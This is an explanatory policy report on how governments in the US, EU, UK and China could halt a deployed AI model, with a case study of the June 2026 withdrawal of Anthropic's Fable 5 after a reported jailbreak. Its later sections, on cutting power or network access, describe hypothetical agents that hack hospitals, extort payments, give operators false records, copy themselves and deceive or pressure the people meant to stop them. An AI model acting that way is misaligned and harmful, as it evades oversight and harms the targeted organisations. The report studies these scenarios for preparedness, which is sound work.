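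But an American hospital that uses an American model exports nothing. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States does count as an export, so a developer that can't tell which users are foreign might have to withdraw a model from everyone. However, the Commerce Department has advised since 2009 that letting customers use software on a provider's servers is not in itself an export of the software. A developer that went to court would rely on that advice.

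The president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The act lets him block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, so it works best against a foreign developer. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used rules made under IEEPA to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans and, from 29 September, from sending them updates. Americans who already had the software could still lawfully run it. A faulty update from an American developer would not be a foreign threat unless hackers abroad were exploiting it.

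The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) exempts personal communications and informational material. Federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked President Trump's 2020 restrictions on TikTok, and on the right to free speech when they blocked his restrictions on WeChat. The developer of a model that writes text could make both arguments. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs, so judges would probably be sceptical that the Act's general wording covers an AI shutdown.

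The Defense Production Act is mainly for getting things made. It lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Claude on the Pentagon's terms, not to halt its use. President Biden used the Act's information-gathering power in 2023 to require developers to report on the training of their largest models, but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

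The Commerce Department's rules under the Act allow an order that tells a company to stop producing an item or using a facility. A determined government could describe computing capacity as scarce and, on that basis, order a data centre to stop running the model. The developer would reply that the government's real reason was safety, not a shortage, and a judge might well agree.

Section 706 of the Communications Act dates from 1934, and Congress extended it to wired networks in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. A data centre might count as a wired communications facility, because the Act's definition includes equipment and services incidental to transmission. But the president could close it only in war or under a threat of war. Closing it would also stop everything else running there, even if only one model were at fault.

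A court injunction can reach any industry, and a judge can grant a temporary one within a day. The best precedent involves Coreflood, a program that criminals had installed on hundreds of thousands of computers to steal bank details. In April 2011 a federal judge in Connecticut let the Justice Department replace the criminals' control servers with substitutes that sent infected computers in the United States a command to stop running the program. Coreflood started again whenever a computer restarted, so the substitutes had to keep repeating the command. Signals from infected American computers fell from nearly 800,000 a day to under 100,000 in about ten days.

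The government got that order because the criminals were committing fraud. A developer whose update went wrong has probably not broken any law that would let the government ask a judge to stop the model. The government might instead rely on an 1895 Supreme Court decision that upheld an injunction against the leaders of a railway strike because they were obstructing the mail and interstate commerce, but a judge would have to extend that decision to software.

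A president could also order a shutdown without a clear statute and see whether the developer obeyed. President Truman acted without one in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June. An unlawful order can therefore last for weeks, which may be long enough to deal with a faulty update. But a developer that disagreed about the danger could go to court the same day to ask for the order to be blocked.

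It is also unclear which department would take charge. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues urged the government to clarify which agencies are responsible for an AI emergency that crosses departmental boundaries. The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, but a review of the plan by the think tank CNAS, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), still found "open questions around implementation and authorities".

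Experts have shown little enthusiasm for stronger powers. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US specialists to rate 11 kinds of measure. The specialists rated government-imposed restrictions among the least promising and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. They answered in January and February 2025, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and might answer differently now.

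### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, whatever industry uses it. Before making a request, the Commission may discuss voluntary commitments with the developer. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, after sending it preliminary findings and hearing its reply. The Act sets no deadline for most of these steps, so a withdrawal could take months.

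The Commission may also learn of a problem late. A voluntary EU code of practice gives developers who sign it two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A developer could meet those deadlines without reporting anything on the first evening of the running example.

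National market-surveillance authorities supervise AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on models, such as the hospital's agent. An authority that suspects a system is dangerous must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw it, and can set a much shorter deadline. If the company does nothing, the authority can prohibit the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then usually have three months to object. If nobody does, every member state must restrict the system.

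The Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so the authority might struggle to find a rule that the hospital or its software firm had broken. If a developer builds an agent on its own model, the Commission's AI Office can supervise the agent directly, so at least one body would be responsible for both the model and the agent.

The fastest European halt of a widely used AI service came under privacy law. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and controls. The order affected people in every industry because the authority regulates personal data wherever companies use it. But Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also ran on an OpenAI model, remained available. A privacy authority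 would also need a breach of privacy law to act, and a harmful error, such as a hospital ordering the wrong drugs, may not involve one.

### Britain's unused emergency powers

On paper, British ministers come closest to having a general power to halt AI. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which can include disruption to health services, transport, communications or supplies of money and energy. A fault that spread through hospitals, banks and electricity companies could therefore qualify even without an attack, whereas it would not under the US power to protect the grid.

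The regulations can prohibit specified activities, confiscate or destroy property, and make it a crime to disobey an official's direction. A minister could plausibly use them to make every data centre in Britain stop running a named model. The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if going through the King would cause serious delay, so the legal step could take hours. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones.

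No government has used Part 2, even during the coronavirus pandemic. Ministers must show that the need is urgent, existing law may not be enough and the measures are proportionate. This would be difficult for a fault at one hospital. Mason writes in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that many people regard these powers as inadequate for a war. The UK Government (2026) has asked for views ahead of a review of the Act.

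Several specialists say ministers lack the powers they need for AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that "the UK Government does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, told the Commons in June 2026 that there was "no big red button to shut down a data centre" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). The 2004 Act may be broader than they suggest, but officials would probably still have to draft the regulations and find out which companies ran the model while the fault was spreading.

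The UK government rejected calls for a new shutdown power in September 2026, arguing that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). This is a good objection when the danger comes from hackers or reckless developers abroad. It is much weaker when British hospitals are running a faulty agent, because stopping the agent in Britain would prevent the harm there.

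The government's AI risk register includes scenarios in which AI escapes human control, according to a minister's answer of 25 February 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Later that year, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised better preparation for serious incidents involving autonomous systems. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

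### Does China have a single halting authority?

China's government is more centralised, and it has added AI to its general emergency planning. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for mass monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, but the listing does not itself provide a procedure for switching off a model.

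In September 2025, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued more detailed guidance. The guidance sorts generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It also covers the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. It is mostly about what AI service providers should do.

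Zhang and colleagues propose further measures for each phase. Before an emergency, developers and the authorities would set up direct lines for reporting incidents, and companies that rent out computing power would watch for signs that a model was copying itself. During one, the developer would repair the fault as fast as it could, suspend or restrict access to a critically dangerous model, and report to the authorities. Either limit on access would apply to the developer's own staff as well as the public, which matters for incidents during training, such as OpenAI's in September 2026. If a model was spreading, the computing companies would cut off the hardware it needed.

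These are recommendations, and companies would still carry out the shutdown. Zhang and colleagues are more interested in prevention and compare their proposals to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

Chinese officials have already acted quickly against one AI product, the open-source agent OpenClaw. After it spread through technology companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand its users and delete their emails and production data. The restrictions resembled a military stand-down, since the state was mostly giving orders to its own organisations.

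A better example of a halt across companies came in June 2025, during China's university entrance exams. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot AI switched off photo recognition in their chatbots during exam hours so that students couldn't photograph the questions and get answers. It is not publicly known whether officials ordered this. No American official has a clear power to make competing developers switch off the same capability at the same time. The companies had known the exam dates for months, so the episode is weak evidence of how fast they could respond to a surprise.

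Several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers public-facing models and requires security assessments before release. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs the vulnerability database that also published a warning about OpenClaw. Both were supporting agencies in earlier AI talks with the United States, as were the science ministry and the state planning commission, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

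The Communist Party's leaders can presumably overrule all these agencies, and Chinese companies are much less likely than American ones to fight an order in court. So in practice, China probably has a single authority that could order a halt in every industry. That authority would still depend on companies to find and stop the systems. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their strongest models, and the Chinese government cannot remove copies from computers in other countries.

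### Orders and warnings across borders

A government can bind only the companies within its reach. The US government can reach further than most because many leading developers are American. If it has the legal power to make one of them withdraw a hosted model, that model can become unavailable worldwide. The British government can tell companies in Britain to stop using the model, but it can't make an American developer repair it for everyone. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers have proposed a clause that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. A foreign company might cooperate to keep its British customers, but the government would have little means of forcing a company with no staff or property in Britain to comply.

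The United States and China make the most powerful models, and neither can give orders to the other's developers. For three years they have pursued the more modest aim of warning each other. At talks near San Francisco in 2023, both sides agreed that they needed an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When they met in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. The makeup of the delegations probably made the talks harder. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

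The idea came up again in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the US and Chinese governments. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The two governments agreed to establish a channel after their summit later that month.

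In November Bessent said the channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own most advanced models. He said the two governments were still creating it, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that they also expect to exchange advice on testing models before release. Neither government has announced any duty to act on a warning, or any power to order a halt in the other country.

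Even the warnings depend on arrangements that may not exist yet. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

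A direct line between governments would not speed up detection either. After its agent's intrusion into the Australian medical portal, OpenAI took nearly three months to tell the Australian government. If the portal had been Chinese, the US government could not have warned China until OpenAI told US officials.

Triolo also says the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A useful warning might reveal what an American model can do or how it escaped, so officials could hesitate to share it with a rival. Suppose an agent had copied itself and its model onto rented machines in Shanghai. American officials could order the developer to shut down the copies it runs itself, if they found a law that allowed it, and then call Beijing. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe the warning before anyone switched off the rented machines.

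## What happened when the US government had a deployed model withdrawn in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a letter containing an export-control directive about foreign nationals. Within five hours, two of Anthropic's AI models were unavailable worldwide, including to Americans, although the directive did not require the company to cut Americans off.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier, on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive security work. A way around Fable's classifiers, which security researchers call a jailbreak, might therefore give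 someone access to abilities that Anthropic meant to keep for that group. By Thursday Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, was telling the White House that it had found a jailbreak.

### Friday 12 June

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) uses unnamed sources on both sides to reconstruct the hours before the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the exact time of the letter. Pages on two monitoring sites, IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), reproduce the notices that the companies posted that evening.

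| Eastern time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday night | Amazon tells officials about the jailbreak | Axios |
| Friday morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | Axios |
| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Axios |
| 5:21 pm | The directive arrives | Anthropic |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models | IsDown |
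| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud business, AWS, posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | Pingoru |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost Fable 5 | Axios |

The notices record when the companies announced the suspension, so the cut-off itself may have come slightly earlier or later, but Anthropic carried out the directive in less than five hours. Officials had already spent most of a day trying to persuade the company, without success. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials gave no details of the threat when they set the 90-minute deadline, and the company let the deadline pass. It complied only after it received a formal order. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

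Officials knew about Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic says the government helped test the model's safeguards beforehand, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials did not object to the release. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* cites a conflicting report that the administration had tried to stop it.

### How the stop spread

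Anthropic could switch off its own service, but it had to ask AWS to revoke access to the model on Amazon Bedrock. AWS (2026) had announced Fable 5 on both Bedrock, which keeps customers' data within Amazon's infrastructure, and Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operated. According to the AWS notice, Anthropic's request covered all users in all regions. AWS acted at its supplier's request, so the government did not need to send AWS a separate order.

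Companies that offered Fable 5 through their own services followed. GitHub (2026) suspended it the same day in every version of Copilot, its programming assistant. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests on to many developers' models, did the same and told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" the model would return. Netlify, which runs a similar service, reported at 4:25 on Saturday morning that requests to Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). A reseller that only forwards requests may not need to act for a halt to work, because the model no longer responds. Netlify marked the incident as resolved on Monday, more than two weeks before Fable 5 came back, so an official who relied on status pages to check the halt could have concluded that the model was running again.

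The Commerce Department stopped the use of Fable 5 in many industries with one letter to one company. It did not need to know which hospitals or banks used the model, and no sector regulator had to take part. The case therefore offers no evidence on how well those regulators would coordinate if a fault affected several developers' models.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. Anthropic had not published the weights, so there were no downloaded copies to find. The models did not resist, and Anthropic was willing to comply even though it thought the order was wrong. If any of these conditions had been different, the letter might have been only partly effective.

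### Why everyone lost access

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the directive barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a Commerce Department licence, but did not order a general shutdown. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

Given the threat of criminal penalties, cutting off everyone was the safest way for Anthropic to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals in the US. Under the export rules, a German engineer working in Ohio on a temporary visa is a foreign national, but a German with permanent residence is not. Anthropic could not see a user's citizenship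 or immigration status in a request to the model. It knew even less about people who used Fable 5 through another company's software, because that company was the customer.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. A worldwide outage drew more attention to Anthropic's complaint than a partial one would have. But officials had demanded at 1 pm that both models come down. The order covered only foreign nationals, yet it led to the full shutdown because Anthropic could not identify which of its users were foreign nationals.

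The same order might not shut off a model for everyone a second time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer that already had such controls could obey the order and keep serving most Americans, so the order might not stop a faulty agent in an American hospital.

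### The legal basis

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions he relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The letter went further and covered every foreign person in the world, a scope Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

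It is also doubtful that using Fable 5 involves an export at all. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States counts as one, but a Fable user receives only answers and never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the government could argue that access eventually gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. The article finds this unconvincing because the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national a finished program as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from the program.

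Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that lawmakers think the department lacks the power now, and a court might well have agreed. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. By then Fable 5 had been off for 11 days, and the department lifted the controls a week after the suit. So an order with a weak legal basis can still keep a model offline for as long as the developer obeys it.

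### Was the danger serious?

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that other departments had not reviewed the letter beforehand and did not have to. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report as an isolated finding. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cites anonymous sources for a possible fear that a group linked to China would exploit the jailbreak.

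Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. On 12 June it said that the technique consisted mainly of asking Fable 5 to read a piece of software and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and says that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not take this particular ability away from attackers. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the response was disproportionate.

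Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, and Kessler did not tell the committee what the government's evaluation had found. The two positions are partly compatible, since the Amazon researchers may have obtained nothing dangerous while officials reasonably worried that a better jailbreak would follow. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It argues that extra monitoring would catch such an attack quickly, and that a standard strict enough to require Fable 5's withdrawal would stop nearly every new model.

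Some observers had little sympathy for Anthropic. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that a company that describes its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised similar concerns on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asked whether the developer had had a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade the department to restore access and who would decide. One of the four was Ted Lieu, the congressman behind the AI Kill Switch Act, who supports shutdown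 powers but wanted to know the grounds for this order.

### What customers lost

The withdrawal was much less disruptive because Anthropic's other models remained available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which was less powerful than Fable 5. New sessions in Anthropic's own products switched to Opus 4.8 or the user's default model, according to Claude Marketplaces, while software that specified Fable 5 by name got an error message. The State of AI reports that sessions already under way failed and that large customers' contracts gave them no exemption.

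If the hospital in the running example had built its ordering agent on Fable 5, the agent would have stopped that Friday night unless the software firm had set up a substitute. Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may need to check a substitute against their own policies, their promises to customers and the rules of their industry. It also tells them to look for any forgotten connections to the suspended models, especially in software that automatically adopts the newest model.

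The organisations using Mythos 5 lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their systems before attackers did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the loss also weakened the cyber defences of US allies. But there are no documented injuries or failures of essential services. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, as with Tay and Galactica, which were also withdrawn soon after release.

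### The terms of return

The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. The Next Web reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to search for security weaknesses and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models.

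Anthropic also publicly promised the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It said the industry standard it hoped to develop with officials would be voluntary. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the administration's process for new models. Given that warning and the June withdrawal, developers may not feel free to refuse the standard.

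Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and GitHub restored it in Copilot the same day, according to a copy of GitHub's post on TraeAI (2026). However, Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* reports that one request failed with an error related to the data-retention setting, and that another type of connection returned an error in every region the tester tried, saying the model did not exist.

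The restored model also behaved differently. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passed them to Opus 4.8. Some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. A company that had built an agent on the June version would have needed to retest it before relying on the July version.

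## Could the authorities cut the power or the network instead?

Anthropic obeyed the June directive within hours. If a developer refused, or had lost control of its own system, shutting it down would be harder than many people assume. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a company can turn off a single server, but the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so they have no single off switch. The article also reports President Trump's more confident view that we "always have something to stop them".

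*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), written for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, calls disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop". It concludes that if an AI system escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough.

### Six steps, from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

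| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily or cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
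| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Companies that carry or host the traffic | Many companies have to act, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

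An order to a data centre's operator would usually stop the machines sooner than an order to the utility, provided the operator obeyed. The utility controls only the supply from outside, while the operator controls the batteries and generators as well as the machines. Many data centres also have an emergency power-off button for fires.

Officials would need to cut the power only if the earlier steps had failed. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, the system might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. Several of these failures could plausibly happen at once, because a capable system could cause them all by deceiving or pressuring the people responsible for stopping it.

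Companies may be unwilling to shut down a model even without such deception. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that companies are reluctant to shut down models that earn them revenue, and that they have explained away earlier warning signs instead of taking models offline. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of this claim, though they mainly affected internal work rather than paying customers.

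### When a power cut might be worth trying

A power cut would make little sense in the running example, because the developer can restore the old version. Colgan and colleagues focus on a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable hardware but that its developer can't switch off. They exclude ordinary malfunctions and human misuse, because officials can order an owner to act in those cases. They also exclude a threat to civilisation, in which officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

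In their illustration, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments from them. It gives the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model developer's licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

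The analysis covers only US law and assumes that the agent cannot quickly establish itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues say that some agents already seem able to move to almost any device. If an agent can move faster than people can find it and issue an order, cutting the power or the network is unlikely to work.

That leaves a fairly narrow set of cases. An agent that can break into hundreds of organisations might well find another computer to run on. It could still be unable to move if it depended on a particular large model, since the weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes and need specialised chips to run. But officials would have to decide whether to cut the power without knowing whether a second copy existed.

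### What electricity law allows

According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for software in one building that harms people thousands of miles away. A utility can generally disconnect a customer without notice if their equipment is dangerous or threatens the grid. But a data centre that hosts a rogue agent may be drawing power normally and paying its bills. A utility that cut it off anyway could face claims from every company with machines in the building.

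Federal Power Act orders mostly direct the supply of electricity, and recent ones have treated data centres as a source of spare power. Fortune (2026) reports that during a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Secretary let grid operators tell data centres to run their backup generators, which he said could produce 35 gigawatts. PJM, the grid coordinator whose region includes Virginia, wants a similar arrangement for future emergencies. According to Spotlight PA (2026), it could move large users onto backup generators or make them use less power if they had not brought their own supply to the grid. Both measures free up electricity for other customers, but a data centre on backup generators can keep running its AI models.

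Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to compel a shutdown is through the courts. Their hacking agent would give the government a better case than a faulty update would, because the agent's intrusions and payment demands resemble the fraud in the Coreflood case. A judge would still have to decide who was responsible for them. Before going to court, the government would have to trace the agent to a building, work out whom to name in the order and gather enough evidence to persuade the judge. Heatmap notes that the agent might copy itself in the meantime.

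Colgan and colleagues list five ways the shutdown could fail even with an order, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply.

### Finding the right building

Colgan and colleagues are concerned with the places that serve a model, meaning those that run it for its users. Serving takes far less computing power than training, so these places can be smaller, more numerous and harder to find than the enormous training data centres people may picture when they imagine cutting the power.

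Training repeatedly adjusts all of a model's weights over trillions of words of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Running the finished model takes about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore have to process about 45 trillion tokens to use as much computation as its training did. One agent processing 1,000 tokens a second would take about 1,400 years to do that.

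Training also has to finish in a reasonable time, so developers link thousands of chips together. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, on about 16,000 chips, but a compressed version can run on one server with eight chips, which draws roughly as much power as eight American homes. Today's strongest models may need several servers. An escaped agent needs only enough machines to run itself, not the huge data centres a developer needs to run copies for millions of users.

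PJM's proposal includes a registry of large electricity users, which would help officials find the biggest sites. It would be much less useful for finding one server in a colocation building. The utility's customer there is usually the building's operator, so the utility may not know which companies have machines inside, let alone which models they run. Cutting power to the whole building to stop one agent would also stop the other companies' machines.

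### What happens when a data centre loses the grid

Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid, presumably the disturbances in Northern Virginia in July 2024 and July 2026.

In the more recent one, a transmission line failed early on 22 July. The data centres' own controls disconnected them from the grid and started their backup systems, according to the local utility, as reported in Shafaqna's *Sudden power outage at Virginia data centers* (2026). Demand fell by 3.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors, according to Howland's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026). PJM called it the largest such event in its history.

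Savalia (2026) points out in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that NERC had already investigated the 2024 event. A fault on a transmission line caused a series of voltage dips, and data centres using about 1.5 gigawatts switched to backup power. Many stayed on it until staff reconnected them by hand.

The events show that a data centre can keep working after it loses grid power, as its designers intended, although nobody was trying to stop an AI system on either day. Batteries power the machines for the few minutes it takes to start the generators, and many sites store enough diesel for a day or two. Officials could try to block further fuel deliveries, so a grid cut might work eventually, though probably too late to stop a fast-moving agent. A grid cut would have even less effect at a site with its own gas turbines.

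A sudden cut can also endanger the grid. Operators have to keep supply and demand in balance from second to second, and when many data centres disconnect at once, the grid suddenly has too much power. The July 2026 event disturbed voltages as far away as Chicago. PJM is considering rules that would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. Disconnecting several large sites at once would create the kind of shock that PJM is trying to prevent, so officials would probably have to disconnect them in stages.

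### Cutting the network

Disconnecting a data centre from the internet would leave its machines running, but the agent could no longer reach the hospitals it was attacking. Disconnection would also be easier to reverse than a power cut, and investigators could examine the machines while they were still on.

Cutting a data centre's network access would require action from companies including the colocation operator, the transit providers that carry traffic between networks, and the internet exchanges where networks connect. A large data centre usually has several connections so that it stays online if one fails. Colgan and colleagues warn that the authorities would have to close every path and that existing legal powers are poorly suited to the task. For example, the president's power over wired networks under the Communications Act requires war or a threat of war.

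During mass protests in January 2011, Egypt's government ordered a handful of internet providers to shut down, and most Egyptian networks went offline within about an hour. They stayed offline for five days. A similar shutdown would be harder in the United States, which has thousands of networks and many more connections abroad, and where companies could ask a court to block the order. A national shutdown is also far broader than needed to isolate one building.

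### Options for a system that has spread worldwide

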